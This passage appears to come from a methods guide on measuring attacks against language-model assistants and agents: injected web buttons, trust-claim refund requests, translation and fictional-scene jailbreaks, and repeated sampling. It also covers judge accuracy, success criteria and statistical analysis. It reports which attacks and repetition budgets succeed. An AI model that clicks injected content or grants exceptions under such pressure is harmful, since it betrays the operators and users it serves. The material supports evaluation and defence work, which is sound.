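Average success rates appear fairly stable across runs. When Korgul and colleagues ran a sample of 120 cases three times, the rates differed by less than 3%. Results for individual cases can still change. Gemini 2.5 Flash followed a calendar injection in one run and dismissed the same text as a distraction in another, so a single run is not enough to conclude that a model resists the attack in a given case.

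Because the attack texts are fixed, the researchers could compare their effects across models. On average, 82.5% of the cases that worked on GPT-5 also worked on each of the other models, compared with 39.1% for cases that worked on DeepSeek-R1. The researchers suggest that attackers could develop attacks on the strongest model and reuse them on weaker ones. But part of the difference arises because DeepSeek-R1 clicked in 273 cases and GPT-5 in only 80. At most 29% of DeepSeek-R1's cases could therefore have worked on GPT-5, and 26% did.

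### What a click shows

A program can detect a click, so no judge has to interpret the agent's reply. Korgul and colleagues also chose this measure because it separates the agent's response to the first text from its behaviour on the attacker's page. On that page, the attacker controls what the agent reads and can try to obtain passwords or other data. A click doesn't show that those attempts would succeed, because an agent that left the page immediately would get the same score as one that entered a password.

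A click also does not show that the persuasion worked. The design has no arm with neutral text beside the same button, so the 25% cannot be attributed to the persuasive cue. Whether the injection used a button or a link also had a large effect. In a separate test of 35 matched pairs of injections on one email task, agents clicked 46% to 66% of the buttons but only 6% to 9% of the links, depending on the model.

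Click rates differed between the principles of persuasion, each of which appeared in 540 runs. Agents clicked in 32% of the runs that cited other people's behaviour and 18% of those that appealed to a shared identity. Each combination of principle and manipulation method had only one template, so the difference could come from the wording rather than the principle.

In some cases, the agent may have clicked to try to finish its task. The injected text can replace the information the agent needs with a claim that clicking will reveal it. In its recorded reasoning for one email task, DeepSeek-R1 treated the button as a way to see the rest of the message. Real websites have such buttons, so the benchmark would benefit from an arm in which clicking is the right action.

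The absence of a click is just as ambiguous. In 639 runs, the agent reached the 35-step limit after encountering the injected text, which suggests that it was stuck. Llama 4 Maverick's low attack rate is also hard to interpret, because the model completed only 22% of the tasks even without an attack. In one run without a click, Claude Sonnet 3.7 warned the user about suspicious reviews, while in another, GPT-5 ignored the injected text without mentioning it.

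A benchmark can tell these cases apart by recording whether the agent saw the injected text, whether it clicked, what it did on the next page and whether it finished the original task. The shop's testers can observe the harm more directly, because the order database shows whether the assistant issued the refund.

Korgul and colleagues promised to release their scripts, settings and exact model identifiers once the paper was accepted. A second team could use these to rerun all 630 cases. The website copies are hosted at public addresses, and their owners could change or remove them, so the team should save its own copies before it starts.

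## Defining success and checking the judge

A program can check whether an agent clicked a link or issued a refund, but most trust-based attacks end in a written reply, and someone has to decide whether that reply gave the attacker what she wanted. Testers therefore need a success criterion and a judge that applies it with few errors. A flaw in either can make a trust cue look stronger or weaker than it is.

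### What counts as success

Some studies count an attack as successful if the model does not apologise, and others only if the model completes a task. The table lists five criteria, from loosest to strictest, with invented replies to the customer who wants a refund for her 45-day-old headphones.

| Criterion | The attack succeeds if | An invented reply that just meets it |
|---|---|---|
| No refusal phrase | The reply contains none of a fixed list of refusal expressions | The assistant explains how to pack a parcel |
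| Willingness | The assistant says it will help | It says it would be glad to help, but offers nothing |
| Partial content | The reply gives some of what she asked for | It refunds the delivery charge |
| Usable content | The reply gives her everything she needs | It confirms a full refund in writing |
| Observable act | A program finds a specified event in the records | The order database shows the refund |

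*JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the criteria behind seven earlier attack studies. Some checked only for a refusal or a direct response, some rated harmfulness or clarity, and others applied the usage policy of Meta or OpenAI. For *JailMeter* itself, the reply must show an understanding of the attacker's intent and answer it completely and clearly. An attack that gets only the delivery charge refunded fails by that standard but succeeds under the partial-content criterion.

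The right criterion depends on the harm. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues point out in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) that help with a harmful activity may have to be correct and actionable to count, whereas a harassing message can do harm as soon as the model writes it. In the shop, the harm is a breach of policy, so refunding a delivery charge counts if the policy forbids it, however little the customer gains.

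An observable act is the easiest success criterion to reproduce. Testers could put a random code in the system prompt, tell the assistant never to reveal it, and count a success whenever the exact code appears in a reply. Anyone who reruns this check on the saved replies will get the same result. But the check misses a code the assistant spells out with spaces or describes in words. Leaking a code is also a different failure from granting a refund.

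The order database has a similar gap, because it doesn't record refunds that the assistant has only promised. The shop's criterion covers both refunds and promises, so a program can check the database for refunds, and the judge only has to check the replies for promises.

### The StrongREJECT score

Many replies to attacks don't refuse but contain little that an attacker could use. Souly and colleagues designed StrongREJECT in 2024 to give such replies low scores. A language model reads the request and the reply and decides whether the reply refuses (r = 1 if it does, 0 if not). It also rates from 1 to 5 how specific (s) and how convincing (c) the reply is. The published formula, as Nguyen and colleagues give it, is

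z = (1 − r)(s + c − 2)/8.

A refusal scores 0. For any other reply, the sum of the two ratings lies between 2 and 10, so subtracting 2 and dividing by 8 puts the score between 0 and 1.

A reply that doesn't refuse and gets 2 for specificity and 4 for convincingness scores (2 + 4 − 2)/8 = 0.5. Nguyen and colleagues count only scores above 0.5 as successes, so this attack fails, but one more point on either rating would raise the score to 0.625 and make it a success. The scoring instructions tell the judge to choose the higher rating when unsure, which will push some borderline replies over the threshold.

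Small differences in the arithmetic can also change whether a reply passes. The thesis behind the study leaves the rescaling step out of its equation, and Nguyen and colleagues say the code still needs checking. If a team just divided the sum of the ratings by 10, scores would not exceed 1, but the same reply would score 0.6 and pass.

StrongREJECT suits requests for instructions better than requests for refunds. A one-line confirmation of a refund contains little detail, yet it gives the customer what she wanted. The shop needs a rubric based on whether the reply grants or promises an exception and whether the order record authorises it.

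### The same attacks under three judges

Nguyen and colleagues tested how much the judge matters by running eight attacks on three small open models, using 50 harmful requests, and scoring the replies with three judges. The simplest, keyword matching, counts any reply without a listed refusal phrase as a success. The second is a classifier trained on people's preferences between pairs of replies. The third is the model Qwen3-30B following the StrongREJECT instructions. The table gives success rates over the 150 combinations of request and model for three of the attacks and for the unmodified requests.

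| Attack | Keyword matching | Classifier | Rubric judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Persuasive prompts | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Nested fictional scenes | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| No attack | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Translating requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic was the most successful of the eight attacks under keyword matching and the classifier, but the least successful under the rubric judge. The researchers read the 50 final replies from one model, Vicuna, that were selected for the classifier, and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. These replies contained no refusal phrase but didn't answer the request.

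Of the eight attacks, persuasive prompts are the closest to trust cues. They had the highest success rate under the rubric judge, almost eight times their rate under the classifier. A team that used only the classifier would have concluded that persuasion hardly works on these models.

The disagreement doesn't show which judge is wrong. The judges may apply different criteria, in which case both verdicts may be correct. For example, one judge may check for refusal phrases and the other for useful content, and a reply can contain neither. The judges may also apply the same criterion but make different errors. To tell these cases apart, researchers need independent human labels for the same replies, which Nguyen and colleagues didn't collect for the eight attacks.

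The three judges may not have scored the same replies. The persuasion attack produced five replies to each request. Keyword matching counted a success if any of the five lacked a refusal phrase. A separate model selected one reply for the classifier. The rubric judge scored all five, and the highest score counted. Qwen3-30B, the judge that produced the 52.7% figure, had also written the persuasive prompts, so it was not independent of the attack.

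Nguyen and colleagues made one informal check, sending each unmodified request to Llama 2 100 times. A manual reading found a success for about 42% of the requests, compared with 50% for the rubric judge, 80% for the classifier and 100% for keyword matching. The rubric judge came closest to the manual reading, but that reading was subjective, and none of the replies came from an attack.

### Six judges against human labels

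Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared StrongREJECT and five other judges with human labels on two existing sets of replies. HarmBench is a classifier trained to recognise specific harmful behaviours. JailbreakBench prompts a language model for a single verdict, while JailbreakRadar prompts one to apply three criteria. JADES divides the request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each. JailMeter extracts the relevant parts of a reply before judging them. Mu ran every judge except HarmBench on the same underlying model, so that differences between them would come from their methods.

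The first set, JailbreakQR, has 400 replies from four models under five attacks, and three people labelled each reply. JADES matched the human labels 92.3% of the time, compared with 89.5% for StrongREJECT and 88.3% for HarmBench. JADES wrongly flagged as successes 5.8% of the replies that people labelled as failures. Its precision, the share of flagged replies that people also labelled as successes, works out at about 95%.

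The second set, JailMeter-Eva, is harder because it leaves out explicit refusals. Huang and colleagues built it by putting 60 harmful questions to GPT-4o mini under a range of attacks. They labelled 330 of the replies, 73 of them as successes. The table shows three of Mu's judges on this set. Some of the figures are calculated from others that Mu reports. The false-positive rate is the share of human-labelled failures that the judge flagged.

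| Judge | Accuracy | Precision | False-positive rate | Replies flagged as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JADES | 95.2% | 87% | 3.9% | 77 |
| StrongREJECT | 93.0% | 81% | 5.8% | 80 |
| JailbreakBench | 85.5% | 65% | 11.7% | 85 |

JailbreakBench flagged 85 replies, which would give a success rate of 25.8%, less than 4 points above the human figure of 22.1%. Yet it misjudged 48 replies, wrongly flagging 30 and missing 18, and these errors mostly cancelled out. A judge can therefore come close to the human success rate without being reliable, and its errors might not cancel out on replies from another model or arm.

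Accuracy can also mislead when successes are rare. Huang and colleagues tested a method based on the safety classifier Llama Guard on the same 330 replies. It found none of the 73 successes, but its accuracy was 77.9% because it correctly labeled the other 257 replies as failures.

Both sets are in English, contain only a few hundred replies from older models, and were not designed to test trust cues. JADES introduced JailbreakQR and JailMeter introduced JailMeter-Eva, so each set may share assumptions with the judge from the same paper. JADES did best on both, however, so its lead doesn't depend on JailbreakQR. The sets also define success differently. Mu counted the partial successes in JailbreakQR as successes, whereas JailMeter-Eva requires a complete answer.

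A judge's accuracy also depends on the model that runs it. The StrongREJECT rubric found only 25.7% of the successes in JailMeter-Eva when Huang and colleagues ran it with GPT-4o mini. Mu's figures imply that the same rubric found about 89% of them with a newer Qwen model. Huang and colleagues appear to have scored only 314 of the 330 replies, but the 16 missing replies are too few to explain the gap. The two studies also used different temperatures, so the model may not be the only cause. A team that adopts a published rubric therefore still has to check it with its own judge model and settings.

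### Errors that depend on the replies

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four judges on 596 replies, about 45% of which people had labelled as harmful. From the figures Gao reports, the HarmBench classifier would give a success rate of about 53%, and three small general-purpose models would give about 36%, 8% and 3%. Of the replies flagged by the model that would give 8%, 94% were harmful, but it missed five out of every six harmful replies. Gao didn't tune the instructions for the general-purpose models, so better wording might have helped. Gao also found that adding harmless text around a harmful reply often reversed these models' verdicts.

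The HarmBench classifier agreed with people on 90% of Gao's replies, but it did much worse in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026), which collected human labels for 6,642 replies from four open models under five kinds of attack, including plain requests. On sets with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, where random guessing would be right 50% of the time, the classifier's accuracy for plain requests ranged from 45% on Llama-3.1-8B to 58% on a larger Gemma model.

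Those figures apply only to difficult replies, because the researchers sent human labellers only the replies that an automatic StrongREJECT judge had already flagged, which removed most plain refusals. The labellers found 1,437 of the flagged replies harmful, or 22% (the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies). The study is strong evidence that many flagged replies were false alarms, but it can't show how many successful attacks the judge missed.

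Using several judges doesn't solve the problem. Schwinn and colleagues found behaviours on which four judges agreed almost unanimously and were usually wrong. The judges apparently shared weaknesses, so a majority vote would have repeated their mistakes.

For trust cues, the main danger is that the judge makes different errors in the two arms. A friendly customer may get a friendlier reply, and a judge could mistake the warmth for consent. There is little evidence on whether this happens. Nguyen and colleagues had three small models rate the general quality of answers rewritten in different tones, and all three scored the cheerful versions lower than the originals. Those ratings didn't measure attack success, so the shop's testers can't infer from them which way a friendly tone would bias their own judge.

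### From the observed rate to the true rate

If the testers know how often the judge makes each kind of error, they can calculate its effect on the success rate. The true-positive rate, or TPR, is the share of real successes that the judge flags. The false-positive rate, or FPR, is the share of real failures that it flags by mistake. As before, s is the ideal expert's verdict on a reply, J is the judge's, and α is the true success rate:

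TPR = Pr(J = 1 | s = 1)

FPR = Pr(J = 1 | s = 0)

Every flagged reply is either a real success or a real failure. Real successes make up a share α of all replies, so correctly flagged ones make up TPR × α. Real failures make up 1 − α, so wrongly flagged ones make up FPR × (1 − α). The expected observed rate, q, is their sum:

q = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

In another invented example from the shop, the assistant actually grants 20% of requests in the control arm and 34% in the arm with the trust cue, so the true effect of the cue is 14 percentage points. The judge's TPR is 0.90 in both arms. The table shows the judge's results when its FPR is 0.05 in both arms, and when friendlier replies raise the FPR to 0.15 in the cue arm.

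| | Control arm | Cue arm, FPR 0.05 | Cue arm, FPR 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real successes flagged | 0.90 × 20% = 18.0% | 0.90 × 34% = 30.6% | 0.90 × 34% = 30.6% |
| Real failures flagged | 0.05 × 80% = 4.0% | 0.05 × 66% = 3.3% | 0.15 × 66% = 9.9% |
| Observed rate | 22.0% | 33.9% | 40.5% |
| Gap from the control arm | | 11.9 points | 18.5 points |

If the judge has the same error rates in both arms, the measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by TPR − FPR. Here that factor is 0.85, so a true gap of 14 points would be measured as 11.9. If the error rates differ between arms, the measured gap can be larger than the true one, and an effect can appear where there is none. For example, if the true rate were 20% in both arms, the higher FPR with the cue would still produce observed rates of 30% with the cue and 22% without it.

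Chouldechova and colleagues show that a judge can be equally accurate on two equally vulnerable systems and still make one look more vulnerable. In their example, attacks actually succeed half the time on each system, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. It reports success rates of 46% for one system and 60% for the other because it misses more successes on the first and raises more false alarms on the second.

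To correct an observed rate, the testers solve the equation for α:

α = (q − FPR)/(TPR − FPR).

For the control arm, this gives (0.22 − 0.05)/0.85 = 0.20. For the cue arm, it gives (0.339 − 0.05)/0.85 = 0.34 with the lower FPR and (0.405 − 0.15)/0.75 = 0.34 with the higher one. Subtracting the control rate from either cue rate recovers the true effect of 14 points.

The correction works only if it uses separate error rates for each arm. If the testers combined all the real failures from the second case, they would get a single FPR of about 0.095. Using it for both arms would produce a cue effect of 23 points, further from the truth than the uncorrected 18.5.

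The testers have to estimate the TPR and FPR from replies that have both a human label and a judge's verdict. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) does this by counting how many human-labelled successes and how many human-labelled failures the judge flags. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) combines a small set of such replies with a much larger set that only the judge has scored. Its method assumes both sets are random samples from the same source, so human labels from the control arm can't replace labels from the cue arm.

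Testers also need to check how a published "false positive rate" was calculated. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports a rate of 3.7%, which is 10 wrongly flagged replies out of all 270 that people checked. The correction requires the share of failed attacks that the judge wrongly flagged, which was about 13%.

Gao and Schwinn and colleagues use a simpler correction, multiplying the observed rate by the judge's precision. In the shop's cue arm with the higher false positive rate, precision is 30.6/40.5, or about 76%, so the corrected rate is 30.6%. This removes the false positives but doesn't add back the successes the judge missed, so, as Gao notes, it doesn't help with judges that miss many successes.

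The testers can find the missing successes by also having people label some of the replies the judge didn't flag. In this example, the judge didn't flag 59.5% of the cue arm's replies, and about 5.7% of those are real successes. Including them adds 3.4 points and brings the rate back to 34%.

The number of human labels usually limits how precisely the effect can be estimated. Suppose each arm has 400 replies and people label a random 100 in each arm. If we treat the replies as independent, the labels alone would give a 95% interval of about ±12 points around the 14-point effect. Combining them with the judge's verdicts as just described would narrow the interval to about ±9 points. If people labelled all 800 replies, it would be about ±6 points.

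### When people reasonably disagree

These calculations assume that every reply has one correct label, but some don't. For example, the shop's assistant might say that a refund should be possible and that it has passed the request to a manager. One reader may see a promise and another a referral, and the policy may support both readings. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) calls a rating task indeterminate when more than one rating can be correct. It shows that a judge can look best when every rater must choose a single answer, yet be among the worst when the comparison allows several. This happens because people and judges resolve the ambiguity differently when they have to choose.

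Clearer rules can settle many of these cases. The shop's testers could decide, for example, that a statement about what a manager might do is never a promise. Raters need a third label for the remaining replies, which fit either verdict. The report can then give the cue effect twice, with those replies counted first as failures and then as successes.

In another invented example with 400 replies per arm, the cue arm has 120 clear successes and 16 debatable replies, and the control arm has 72 and 20. The effect is 12 percentage points if the debatable replies count as failures and 11 if they count as successes. If a judge counted them as successes only in the cue arm, the effect would be 16 points. Treating debatable replies the same way in both arms matters more here than which way the testers choose.

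### Validating the judge

The testers should hide from the judge which arm a reply came from. They can show it the refund request, the assistant's reply and the order record, but not the supervisor claim or the friendly conversation. Schwinn and colleagues similarly gave their human labellers the original request without the attack. A reply can still reveal the arm, for example by addressing the customer as a supervisor, so a program should replace such titles with a neutral word. Blinding can't remove differences in tone, so the testers still have to measure the judge's errors in each arm.

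Next, the testers draw a random sample of replies from every arm of every target model, including replies the judge didn't flag. Two people who know the policy then label each reply independently, without seeing the arm, the model's name or the judge's verdict. With three target models and two arms, 100 replies from each combination would make 600. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) checked their judge on a human-labelled set of that size, split its errors by type of harm and by target model, and wrote rules for edge cases. A benchmark of trust cues also needs to split the errors by arm.

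A random sample contains few successes if the assistant rarely complies. If it complies with 2% of the requests, 100 replies will include about two successes, too few to estimate the TPR. In that case, the testers can label a larger share of the flagged replies than of the unflagged ones, then weight the results to restore the original proportions. They must still label some unflagged replies to find successes that the judge missed.

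The report should give four counts for each combination of arm and model: successes the judge flagged, successes it missed, failures it flagged and failures it did not flag. Readers can calculate accuracy, precision, TPR and FPR from these, along with the uncertainty in each. A single accuracy figure for the whole benchmark could hide the error that inflated the shop's cue effect from 14 points to 18.5.

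Testers need to write the rules for handling disagreements before they see any results. If the two raters disagree, a third person who doesn't know which arm the reply came from might decide, with the option of marking it as debatable. Testers should also decide in advance what to do when the judge gives an unreadable answer or refuses to rate a reply. Mu used a model with its safety restrictions removed to make such refusals less likely. If testers made these decisions after comparing the arms, they could choose the rules that gave the larger effect, even unintentionally.

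Running the judge twice on the same saved replies shows whether its verdicts are stable. Stability is worth reporting separately from accuracy, because a judge can make the same mistake every time. A model that writes the attacks or decides when to stop them should not also provide the final score, since the attack may have adapted to that model's scoring biases. If the attack draws several replies to each request and keeps the best, the testers also have to validate that selection step, because each extra reply is another chance for a false positive.

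The judge needs to be validated again if its model, instructions or threshold changes. The testers don't need to repeat the conversations if the judge only scored saved replies. They can run the new judge on the human-labelled sample, compare its errors in each arm with the old judge's, and then rescore the remaining replies.

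## Setting the number of attempts and analysing the results

Even if the judge scores every reply correctly, the testers can draw the wrong conclusion from the scores. They have to decide how many attempts an attacker gets at each request, because more attempts raise the success rate without making the attack any better. They also have to treat ten conversations about one request as weaker evidence than conversations about ten different requests.

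### One success in K attempts

A customer who doesn't get her refund can open a new chat and send the same message again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all K of them fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

Nguyen and colleagues give the example of an attack that works 1% of the time. Over 90 attempts, it has about a 60% chance of working at least once.

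Suppose the assistant in the invented shop grants 20% of requests in the control arm and 34% in the arm with the supervisor claim, and that all requests within an arm are equally likely to be granted.

| Attempts per request | Control arm | Supervisor claim | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 34% | 14 points |
| 3 | 49% | 71% | 22 points |
| 10 | 89% | 98% | 9 points |

The gap widens at first and then narrows as both rates approach 100%. With ten attempts, a persistent customer gets her refund 89% of the time without claiming to be anyone. The shop's threat model allows one reply, so its testers should report the 14-point gap as the main result. If real customers can reopen the chat freely, the rates for more attempts matter too.

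The formula always overestimates the success rate over repeated attempts when testers apply it to an average over requests with different success rates. Suppose the assistant always grants 8 of the 40 requests and never grants the other 32. The single-attempt rate is 20%, and it stays at 20% however often the customer tries. If the assistant instead grants half of the requests 40% of the time and never grants the rest, the rate after ten attempts is about 50%, not the 89% that the formula gives.

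The testers can avoid this error by working from the saved replies to each request. If c of n replies succeeded, the share of all possible sets of K replies that contain at least one success is

1 − (n − c choose K) / (n choose K).

If three of ten replies to a request succeed, the estimated chance of at least one success in three attempts is 1 − 35/120, or 71%. Averaging this estimate over all requests gives the success rate for a budget of three attempts, and testers can use the same replies to calculate the rate for any budget up to ten. They must therefore collect all ten replies even when an early one succeeds.

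This method works only for an attacker who resends the same message in a fresh conversation. A customer who changes her story after each refusal has a different chance of success each time, so the testers have to run the whole sequence. Repetition can also help an attacker less than expected. In Jordan's experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol's final replies were identical, character for character, in 23.3% of the pairs of repeated conversations.

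False positives accumulate over repeated attempts, just as real successes do. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of failed replies as successes and its errors are independent, an assistant that never granted an exception would appear to give way on about 40% of requests after ten attempts at each (1 − 0.95^10). Testers can have people check the flagged replies before counting a request as a success.

### Comparing 392 attempts with one

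Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, an older open model. One attack, Generation Exploitation, leaves the request unchanged and samples 392 replies to it, eight under each of 49 settings. A scoring model picks the most promising reply, and a judge decides whether it succeeds. The other attack, GCG, optimises a string of characters over 500 steps, adds it to the request, and samples one reply to the final version. The original study concluded that Generation Exploitation was more effective, with a success rate of 89% compared with 31% for GCG.

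The first rate is for the best of 392 replies, while the second is for a single reply. Even a request with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison, which would count GCG as successful if any of 392 strings from its 500 steps worked.

They also reran the experiment with 49 replies to each request under every setting. The single-attempt success rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts rose with temperature. Higher temperatures lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it slightly above zero for others, and some of those others succeeded at least once in 49 attempts.

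In a further test, they sent 160 plain requests to the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0. At least one reply succeeded for 83% of the requests. In an earlier comparison of 17 attacks, which allowed about 50 attempts, the best attack had a success rate of 88% on that model, and most of the others were below 60%. Repeating a plain request may therefore work about as well as a sophisticated attack.

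The evidence for that conclusion is limited because the two studies used different judges and the 160 prompts include many harmless ones. False positives could also account for part of the 83%. If a judge wrongly flagged 2% of failed replies and its errors were independent, it would flag at least one of 50 failed replies in 64% of cases. But the result is strong enough to show that an attack with 50 attempts needs a control with 50 attempts.

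The same rule applies to trust cues. Suppose the supervisor claim has no effect and the assistant grants 20% of requests in both arms. If the testers allow three attempts with the claim and one without it, they will get rates of 49% and 20% and report an effect of 29 percentage points.

Naming the budget isn't always enough, because researchers use the label "Top-1" for different quantities. Some count a request as successful if any attack in a set works on it, while others calculate each attack's success rate over all requests and report the highest. With the shop's five wordings, the first method gives the success rate for customers who try all five on their request, and the second gives the rate for customers who always use the wording with the best overall record.

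### A change of budget that reversed a ranking

Nguyen and colleagues reversed the ranking of two attacks on the small model Vicuna by changing the attacks' budgets. One attack places the request inside nested fictional scenes. The other has the target model rephrase the request repeatedly, each time building on earlier results.

| Version of the test | Fictional scenes | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|
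| Original | 32% (one reply) | 64% (five searches of up to five rounds) |
| Revised | 66% (five replies) | 16% (one search of up to five rounds) |

A 32-point lead for rewriting became a 50-point lead for the fictional scenes. With five attempts, the fictional scenes succeeded 66% of the time, less than the 85% the simple formula predicts if every request has a 32% chance on each attempt. This gap would be expected if some requests are much harder than others, although chance could also contribute.

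The experiment can't isolate the effect of the number of replies, because the revised rewriting attack also had one starting point instead of five. It therefore had fewer replies to choose from and could explore fewer ways of phrasing the request. Separating these effects would have required a version with five searches of one round each. Rewriting also makes additional calls to rephrase the request and check for refusals, so equal limits on replies don't equalise the total number of calls. Nguyen and colleagues didn't repeat the complete procedure, so they don't claim that another run would produce the same gap.

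A single refusal is weak evidence that a model will keep refusing the same request. In the main benchmark, Llama 2 replied once to each of the 50 plain requests, and none of the three judges found a success. When the researchers collected 100 replies to each request, the rubric judge found at least one success for half of the requests. They used a temperature of 0.8, the default in the software that ran the model, so the result doesn't depend on an unusual setting.

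Some of those successes may be judging errors. With 100 independent replies per request, a 0.7% false-positive rate would by itself produce a 50% success rate. The informal manual reading gave a similar figure, which suggests that most of the successes were real. Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether repeated sampling uncovers harmful answers that the model rarely gives or produces a greater number of incoherent replies that pass the judge.

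### Repeated conversations are not independent

Suppose the shop's testers run ten conversations for each of 40 requests. They have 400 scores per arm, but the ten scores for the headphones refund are likely to be similar because they share the same purchase, price and excuse. More conversations about the headphones would improve the estimate for that request but wouldn't show how the assistant treats expired vouchers.

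The within-request correlation, ρ, measures how similar the scores are. It is 0 if all requests are equally likely to succeed and 1 if the assistant either always grants or always refuses each request. With m conversations per request, the equivalent number of independent conversations is the total divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For ten conversations and a correlation of 0.5,

400 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 400 / 5.5 ≈ 73.

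For an arm with a 20% success rate, the 95% interval is therefore about ±9 points, compared with ±4 points for 400 independent conversations. Repeating the same 40 requests more times would help very little, because even unlimited conversations about them would be equivalent to at most 40/0.5 = 80 independent ones.

Ignoring this kind of grouping can cause large errors in published evaluations. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that the standard error of model scores on a reading test tripled once the calculation accounted for questions that shared a passage. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small.

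The testers should use the temperature that the shop uses and average over several replies. Setting the temperature to 0 would make the assistant give nearly the same answer every time, but it would also change what the testers measure. Suppose a request succeeds 20% of the time without the claim and 34% of the time with it. If the assistant always gave its more common answer, it would refuse in both arms and the effect would disappear. Miller also shows that removing the randomness can increase the differences between questions. If success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, rounding each one to 0 or 1 triples the variance that comes from the choice of questions.

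### Paired differences

The figure of 73 applies to the success rate in one arm but not to the cue effect, because both arms contain the same requests. If the headphones refund is easy to get, it raises the success rate both with and without the claim, and most of that increase cancels out when the testers subtract one rate from the other.

For each request, the testers subtract the success rate with the matched control from the success rate with the claim. The cue effect is the average of these differences over n requests, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by √n. In the invented results for 40 requests, the average is 14 points and the standard deviation is 25 points, so the standard error is 25/√40, or about 4 points. The table compares the resulting 95% interval with those from two other analyses of the same conversations.

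| Method | 95% interval for the cue effect |
|---|---|
| Treat all 400 conversations in each arm as independent | 8 to 20 points |
| Allow for repeated requests but ignore the pairing | 0 to 28 points |
| Analyse the difference for each request | 6 to 22 points |

The first interval is too narrow because it leaves out how much the claim's effect varies between requests. The second is too wide because it includes differences in difficulty that affect both arms. All three intervals treat the five wordings as fixed.

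Pairing and averaging work well together. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) considers two models that each solve about half of the 164 problems in a coding test. With one answer per problem and no pairing, their scores must differ by about 11 percentage points for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. Either pairing the results by problem or averaging over many answers reduces this to about 8 points. Doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4 points.

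### Bootstrap intervals and the sign-flip test

The interval of 6 to 22 points is based on the assumption that the average difference roughly follows a normal distribution. A bootstrap avoids this assumption by simulating new sets of requests. A program draws 40 requests at random from the original 40, allowing repeats, and keeps all the conversations for each request together. It calculates the cue effect for that set, repeats the process 10,000 times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Drawing individual conversations instead would repeat the earlier mistake of treating them as independent.

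A sign-flip test measures how often chance alone would produce an effect at least as large as the observed one. If the claim makes no difference, the labels "claim" and "control" are interchangeable within each request, so a difference of +20 points was just as likely to have been −20. The test recomputes the average difference for every combination of plus and minus signs and counts how many of these averages are at least as far from zero as the observed one.

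In an invented example, six requests have differences of +30, +20, +20, +10, 0 and −10 points, which total 70. The zero has no sign to flip, so there are 2^5 = 32 combinations of signs. Three of them total 70 or more and three total −70 or less, so the p-value is 6/32, or about 0.19. This is weak evidence of an effect, even though four of the six differences are in the expected direction.

Jordan used both methods, with 10,000 bootstrap draws over the 60 requests and an exact sign-flip test for each model. Another useful check is to run the analysis on two samples from the same condition, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* does with two samples of the same model. The shop's testers could randomly label half of the control conversations for each request "claim". If many more than 5% of these random labellings produce a significant effect, the analysis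 contains an error.

A non-significant result doesn't show that the cue has no effect. To conclude that any effect is negligible, the testers have to decide beforehand which effects are too small to matter, such as those between −5 and +5 points, and then show that a 90% interval for the effect lies entirely within that range. With 40 requests and a standard deviation of 25 points, the interval would extend about 6.7 points on either side of the estimate, so even an observed effect of exactly zero wouldn't rule out an effect large enough to matter.

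### Several models and several cues

If the testers examine nine assistants and the claim affects none of them, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level is still 1 − 0.95^9, or 37%, assuming independent tests. Holm's correction keeps this chance at 5% or less. It multiplies the smallest of m p-values by m, the next smallest by m − 1, and so on, then raises any adjusted value that is below the previous one to equal it.

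For example, suppose three assistants have p-values of 0.012, 0.030 and 0.040, all below 0.05. The adjusted values are 0.036, 0.060 and 0.060, so only the first assistant's effect remains significant. In Jordan's study, the correction raised the p-value for Opus 4.8 from 0.0039 to 0.012, and the seven effects that were significant before the correction remained so.

The correction has to include every comparison the testers made. Five kinds of cue tested on three assistants make 15 comparisons, even if the report discusses only the four most striking. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluation results, applies the correction to every pair of models for this reason. It also offers the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings among the significant results. This suits an exploratory search through many cues, where a few false findings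 are acceptable.

Averaging across models can hide important differences. Jordan's harmless warm-up question lowered compliance on average, but a separate test gave very strong evidence that the size of the drop varied by model. The average describes the nine models as a group but poorly predicts the effect on any one of them.

### A model for requests and wordings

Paired differences treat the requests as a sample but not the wordings, so testers who want to cover both need the random-effects model mentioned earlier. For a conversation with request r and wording w, let x be 1 if the message contains the supervisor claim and 0 if it contains that wording's matched control. The model is

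log(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁x + a_r + b_w + x(u_r + v_w),

where P is the probability that the assistant grants the exception. The term a_r describes how easy request r is, and b_w describes what wording w and its control have in common. The terms u_r and v_w describe how much the claim's effect varies between requests and between wordings. A simpler model without u_r and v_w would assume that the claim works equally well everywhere, and its interval for β₁ would usually be too narrow.

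The coefficient β₁ measures the claim's effect on the log odds, which is hard to interpret. If the claim doubles the odds, it raises a 20% chance to 33% but a 2% chance to only about 4%. The testers should therefore use the fitted model to calculate the average change in percentage points. They should also be cautious about the estimated variation between wordings, because five wordings provide little information about it. The software may even estimate this variation as zero, but that would not show that all supervisor claims work equally well.

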